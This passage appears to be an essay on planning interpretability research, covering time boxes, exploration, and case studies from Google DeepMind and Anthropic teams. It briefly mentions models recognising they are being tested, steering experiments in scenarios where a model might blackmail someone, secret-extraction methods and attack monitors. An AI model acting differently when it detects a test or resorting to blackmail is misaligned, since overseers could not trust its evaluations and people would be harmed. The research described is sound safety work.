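A junior researcher could spend two weeks reproducing one method for extracting a secret from a model, then change one thing. For example, they might teach the model about the method first, as a commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested, and test whether the method still works. An AI model can help find mistakes in the code, but it is a poor substitute for a mentor in judging whether the project matters. For that, the researcher should send a two-page write-up to a few people who have done research on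 the problem.

After six weeks, the junior should have a reproduced result, the effect of one change, and some replies from researchers. If the reproduction still doesn't match the paper, a simpler method is a better next step than a more original idea, which would be even harder to check. If the experiments worked but none of the researchers can think of a use for the result, the junior probably chose the wrong change to test. The junior can keep the working code and ask those researchers which result they would use.

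## Combining the two styles

A junior researcher who tries a favourite technique on a mentor's goal is mixing goal-driven and idea-driven research. Experienced researchers mix them too. Some fix the topic and choose the method based on experiments, some set aside part of each week for unrelated ideas, and others switch between exploring and testing within a single project.

### A fixed topic and an open choice of method

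When Perez gave his interview, his team was working on adversarial robustness, or making models resist attempts to trick them. He had a goal-driven reason to choose the topic, because he expected tricked models to do serious harm soon, but he had no such reason to prefer a particular method. The team could defend a model by training it to resist attacks, adding a monitor to detect attacks during use, or using the model's internal activity. They pursued whatever seemed to be working and thought through the reasons at the same time. Sometimes they found a clear argument in the results for switching to another approach.

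This combination suits a problem where people can recognize success but can't predict which method will achieve it. For example, a monitor might catch nearly every attack but also block many harmless requests, and researchers would learn that sooner by testing it for a day than by arguing about it for a week. The fixed topic also makes the methods easy to compare, because researchers can test them all on the same attacks.

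Google DeepMind advises researchers to start with the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering the model, or training a probe (a simple classifier that reads internal activity). They should develop a new method only after the standard ones have fallen short on a task that matters, and should begin by finding out why those fell short. The team gives this advice even to people who chose a problem because they thought only one technique could solve it.

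How easy a method is to try depends on what a researcher already has. The student with the sparse autoencoder already has it running, so it is one of the first methods to try on the problem of models that detect tests. A steering vector is another, and if it works just as well, the student has no reason to build a better autoencoder for this problem.

### Part of the week for something else

Hamming spent about 10% of his time on large questions. Starting at lunch on Fridays, he discussed only what he called "great thoughts", such as how computers would change science. He concluded that Bell Labs, which then ran about nine in ten experiments in the laboratory and one in ten on a computer, would eventually do the reverse. He used those afternoons to work out where his field was going, not to try out techniques, and this would help him choose goals for the rest of the week.

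Schulman suggests instead spending one day a week on something totally different from the main project, though he hasn't tried it himself. He compares this to epsilon-greedy exploration, a rule in reinforcement learning under which a system usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. Without the random actions, the system could stay with a mediocre choice forever because it never tried a better one. One day in a five-day week corresponds to an ε of 0.2, although a researcher would presumably choose the other ideas with some care rather than at random.

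If a researcher spends one day a week trying out other ideas, a main project that needs 100 working days will take 25 weeks instead of 20, and the researcher will have time for 25 one-day trials. If one trial in 50 turned up something better than the main project, the researcher would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one such idea before the project ended. The extra five weeks could be worthwhile for someone with doubts about the main project but a poor choice for someone with a deadline in week 20.

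Perez began his work on model-written evaluations in about the same share of his time, but it was a continuing second project, and he warns junior researchers against taking on one of those. A trial that starts and ends on the same day has much less overhead. A junior researcher could keep Friday afternoons for Hamming's kind of question and save full-day trials for events like the release of a more capable model.

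### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the two styles in sequence. In an exploratory project, researchers set a fixed period in which they follow their curiosity and don't have to think about proxy tasks. The team has found it helpful to pause at least every few days and ask what the main idea is, which directions look most promising, and whether they have been sidetracked.

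When the time is up, the researchers have to show that what they found helps with some task, which they can choose at that point to fit the insight. Ideally, they should discuss the result with someone outside the project, who has less reason to favor it. If they have no task but want to continue, Google DeepMind recommends at most one extension, also of fixed length. The team itself aims to get a good signal within two weeks, a target it calls ambitious.

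Choosing the test after the exploration may sound like cheating, but the test can still fail. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin did a project of this kind under the team's supervision. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They had a reasoning model and the base model it came from, and started by comparing the two models' predictions for each token of the reasoning model's output. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reasoning model gives each possible next token w a probability p(w), and the base model gives it q(w), the divergence at that point is

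D = Σ p(w) × log<sub>2</sub> [p(w) / q(w)].

The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" and "So" a 50% chance each, while the base model gives "Wait" 6.25% and "So" 93.75%, the divergence is about 1.05 bits.

Venhoff and Arcuschin found that the models mostly agreed. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it was decent at reconsidering. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but was bad at judging when to use it.

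They designed the test only after that. They let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to decide when a steering vector should push the base model to reconsider. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, whereas it should have done little better than the base model if reasoning training had mainly taught new skills. A stronger test would compare it with a hybrid that reconsiders equally often but at random moments, since the benefit might come from reconsidering more often and not from better timing.

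Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando also found their test late. While using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, they came across internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these signals made models invent answers instead of responding "I don't know", or respond "I don't know" to easy questions. Many interventions can disrupt a model's "I don't know", so an effect like this could mean very little. It was more convincing here because they had found the signals without considering whether the model refused to answer.

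How strict the final test should be depends on what the project contributes. If the contribution is a method, Google DeepMind considers it crucial to compare it with simpler methods. If the contribution is an understanding of something that matters for safety, a correct and non-trivial prediction can be enough. A project may also contribute something its topic doesn't suggest. Obeso and Ferrando studied made-up answers, but the team thinks their work mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for.

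### How Jack Lindsey's team explores

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people when Google DeepMind described its approach in December 2025, used tasks less, and later in its projects. It would take an interesting question or strange behaviour and try every available tool until someone understood it. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before that, and was wary of focusing on them too much.

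In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an obvious goal was to stop the model from mentioning in its reasoning that it was being tested. Several steering vectors eliminated these mentions but did not make the model blackmail anyone. A researcher with only that goal could have picked any of these vectors and stopped there, without learning whether the model still internally represented the situation as a test. Lindsey's team had to keep experimenting to understand what the vectors were changing.

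With that freedom, a researcher can unintentionally tune a vector to produce blackmail by trying vectors until one does. One precaution is to choose the vector using one set of scenarios and measure misbehaviour on another.

The Assistant project had no clear goal for its first month or two, so it would probably have broken Google DeepMind's rules. A two-week time box with one two-week extension would have ended after four weeks, perhaps before Christina Lu's team noticed the Assistant axis. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had tried to invent proxy tasks from the start.

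Google DeepMind makes an exception for Lindsey's group because of its research taste and its early access to new frontier models, including private data such as transcripts from the models' reinforcement learning. With so much unexplored material, the group was likely to find something, so it mattered less if a bad idea took a while to fail.

Nobody has separated the effects of taste and access. If access explains most of the success, a student outside the lab can get some of the same advantage by studying a new open model in the week it comes out, but if taste explains most of it, the student would do better to keep the time limit on exploration. We also don't know how many month-long explorations at Anthropic found nothing.

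By December 2026, Lindsey's team was also putting significant effort into studying real incidents of misbehaviour. An incident raises a question that clearly matters, and the researchers can still use whatever methods seem likely to answer it.

### Do researchers stop too soon or too late?

Experienced people disagree about which mistake is more common. Schulman thinks researchers switch problems too often, while Google DeepMind thinks many stay too long with lines of work that lead nowhere. Neither has counted cases. Both could be right, because they seem to have different situations in mind.

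Schulman says that when a researcher is trying to get a learning method to work, one wrong detail can hide every sign that the idea could succeed. If a simulated robot falls over on every attempt, the cause may be a bad algorithm or a bug in one line of code, and the failure looks the same in both cases. A bad result is therefore weak evidence against the idea.

In interpretability there is nearly always something more to find, so an interesting result is weak evidence that a project is making progress. A researcher who should drop the project can still get a new result every week and see it as a reason to continue.

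Schulman and the Google DeepMind team also mean different things by switching. Schulman warns against abandoning a problem or a promising idea for a newer one. The Google DeepMind team accepts that someone may work on a difficult problem for months, as long as they try a new approach about every two weeks. It also says that people can treat the end of a time box as a check-in and continue if they have new ideas or see progress. It objects to continuing without deciding to. A researcher could follow both pieces of advice by moving quickly between approaches while being slow to change problems.

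Researchers can find out which mistake they are making by looking at why they stopped or continued past projects. A daily notebook, like the one Schulman keeps, makes this possible. If most abandoned projects ended the week a more exciting idea appeared, the researcher probably leaves too early. If two months of entries describe interesting findings but no prediction that could have failed, the researcher probably stays too long.

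### Five trials in ten weeks

The right length for a time box depends mostly on how often a good idea can be recognised in that time. Suppose a researcher has ten weeks and a supply of ideas, each with a 10% chance of being good. If two weeks are always enough to recognise a good idea, five two-week trials have a 41% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). If half the good ideas show nothing within two weeks, each trial has only a 5% chance of success, and the overall chance falls to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

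The researcher could instead run two trials of five weeks each. Assume that five weeks are always enough:

| Share of good ideas that show something within two weeks | Five two-week trials | Two five-week trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 19% |
| 50% | 23% | 19% |
| 25% | 12% | 19% |

Two-week trials are still slightly better than the longer ones when they miss half the good ideas, because the researcher can try many more ideas. The longer trials are better only when two-week trials would reveal fewer than about 41% of the good ideas.

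Whether to spend more time on an idea is a closer decision. If two weeks of work are enough to recognize half of the good ideas, an idea that has shown nothing by then still has a 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.3% chance of being good. If another two weeks would settle whether it is good, continuing has a 5.3% chance of success, compared with 5% for two weeks on a new idea. The time needed to set up the new idea, or any small sign of progress on the old one, could then decide the choice. If two weeks are enough to recognize 80% of the good ideas, continuing has only a 2.2% chance and starting a new idea has 8%, so the researcher should move on.

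The five trials also have to be reasonably independent. If the student tries five kinds of steering vector that all depend on the model representing test awareness in a simple way, all five could fail because it doesn't.

A longer time box makes sense when experiments are slow. Google DeepMind gives the example of developing new network architectures. If one training run takes nine days, a two-week box leaves no time to fix a mistake and run it again. A longer box also makes sense when one wrong detail could make a good idea appear to fail, or when the researcher has unusual access to something few people have examined.

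Making the trial more sensitive is sometimes better than making it longer. The student could first run a new method on a small model that a colleague has trained to detect one particular clue. If the method can't find even that, the student should look for a bug before concluding anything about the idea. Two days of this work could reduce the share of good ideas that the trial misses from a half to a fifth.

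### A sample half-year

The student who wants to know when a model has detected a test could combine all of this in a 26-week plan. The topic stays fixed, and experiments choose the method:

| Review at the end of | Work since the last review | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Try prompts, a steering vector and the sparse autoencoder on 50 pairs of test and ordinary prompts | Has a simple method already solved the problem? |
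| Week 3 | First time box: explore how a recent open model behaves in tests | What does the best finding predict about prompts nobody has tried yet? |
| Week 5 | One extension, or a second approach | Did a prediction come true that could easily have failed? |
| Week 7 | A last time box | Is any finding worth three months, compared with the best alternative project? |
| Week 12 | Main project | Is there a clear result, or only a sense of progress? |
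| Week 17 | Main project, repeated on a second model | Would success on this task still mean that the goal is closer? |
| Week 22 | Comparison with simpler methods | What would a sceptical colleague want to see before using the result? |
| Week 26 | Write-up | Did most of the half-year go to work that produced something? |

Someone outside the project should attend the reviews in weeks 3, 5 and 7, when the student is most likely to mistake an interesting pattern for a useful one. The student should also write down the best alternative project before week 7, so that there is a specific one to compare against.

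The plan has to allow for finding nothing. If each time box has a 10% chance of success, a student who runs three has a 27% chance of at least one success, or only 14% if a two-week box misses half the good ideas. The student will therefore usually reach week 7 without a success. The remaining 19 weeks should then go to a focused project with a task that somebody has already defined, such as improving a published method for detecting test awareness.

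Between reviews, the student could spend part of each Friday afternoon going over their notebook, as Schulman does with his. Every week or two, Schulman condenses his daily entries into a summary of findings, insights, code he has written and next steps. He often then checks the previous week's summary to see whether he followed up on everything. The student could spend the rest of the afternoon on Hamming's larger questions.

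The student will keep having new ideas after week 7, and should put all but the quickest to try and most promising on the standing list. If the week 26 review shows that the student left several projects half-finished for newer ideas, the next plan should have fewer time boxes and a longer main project. If the student never changed approach and still has no result, the next plan should have shorter time boxes.
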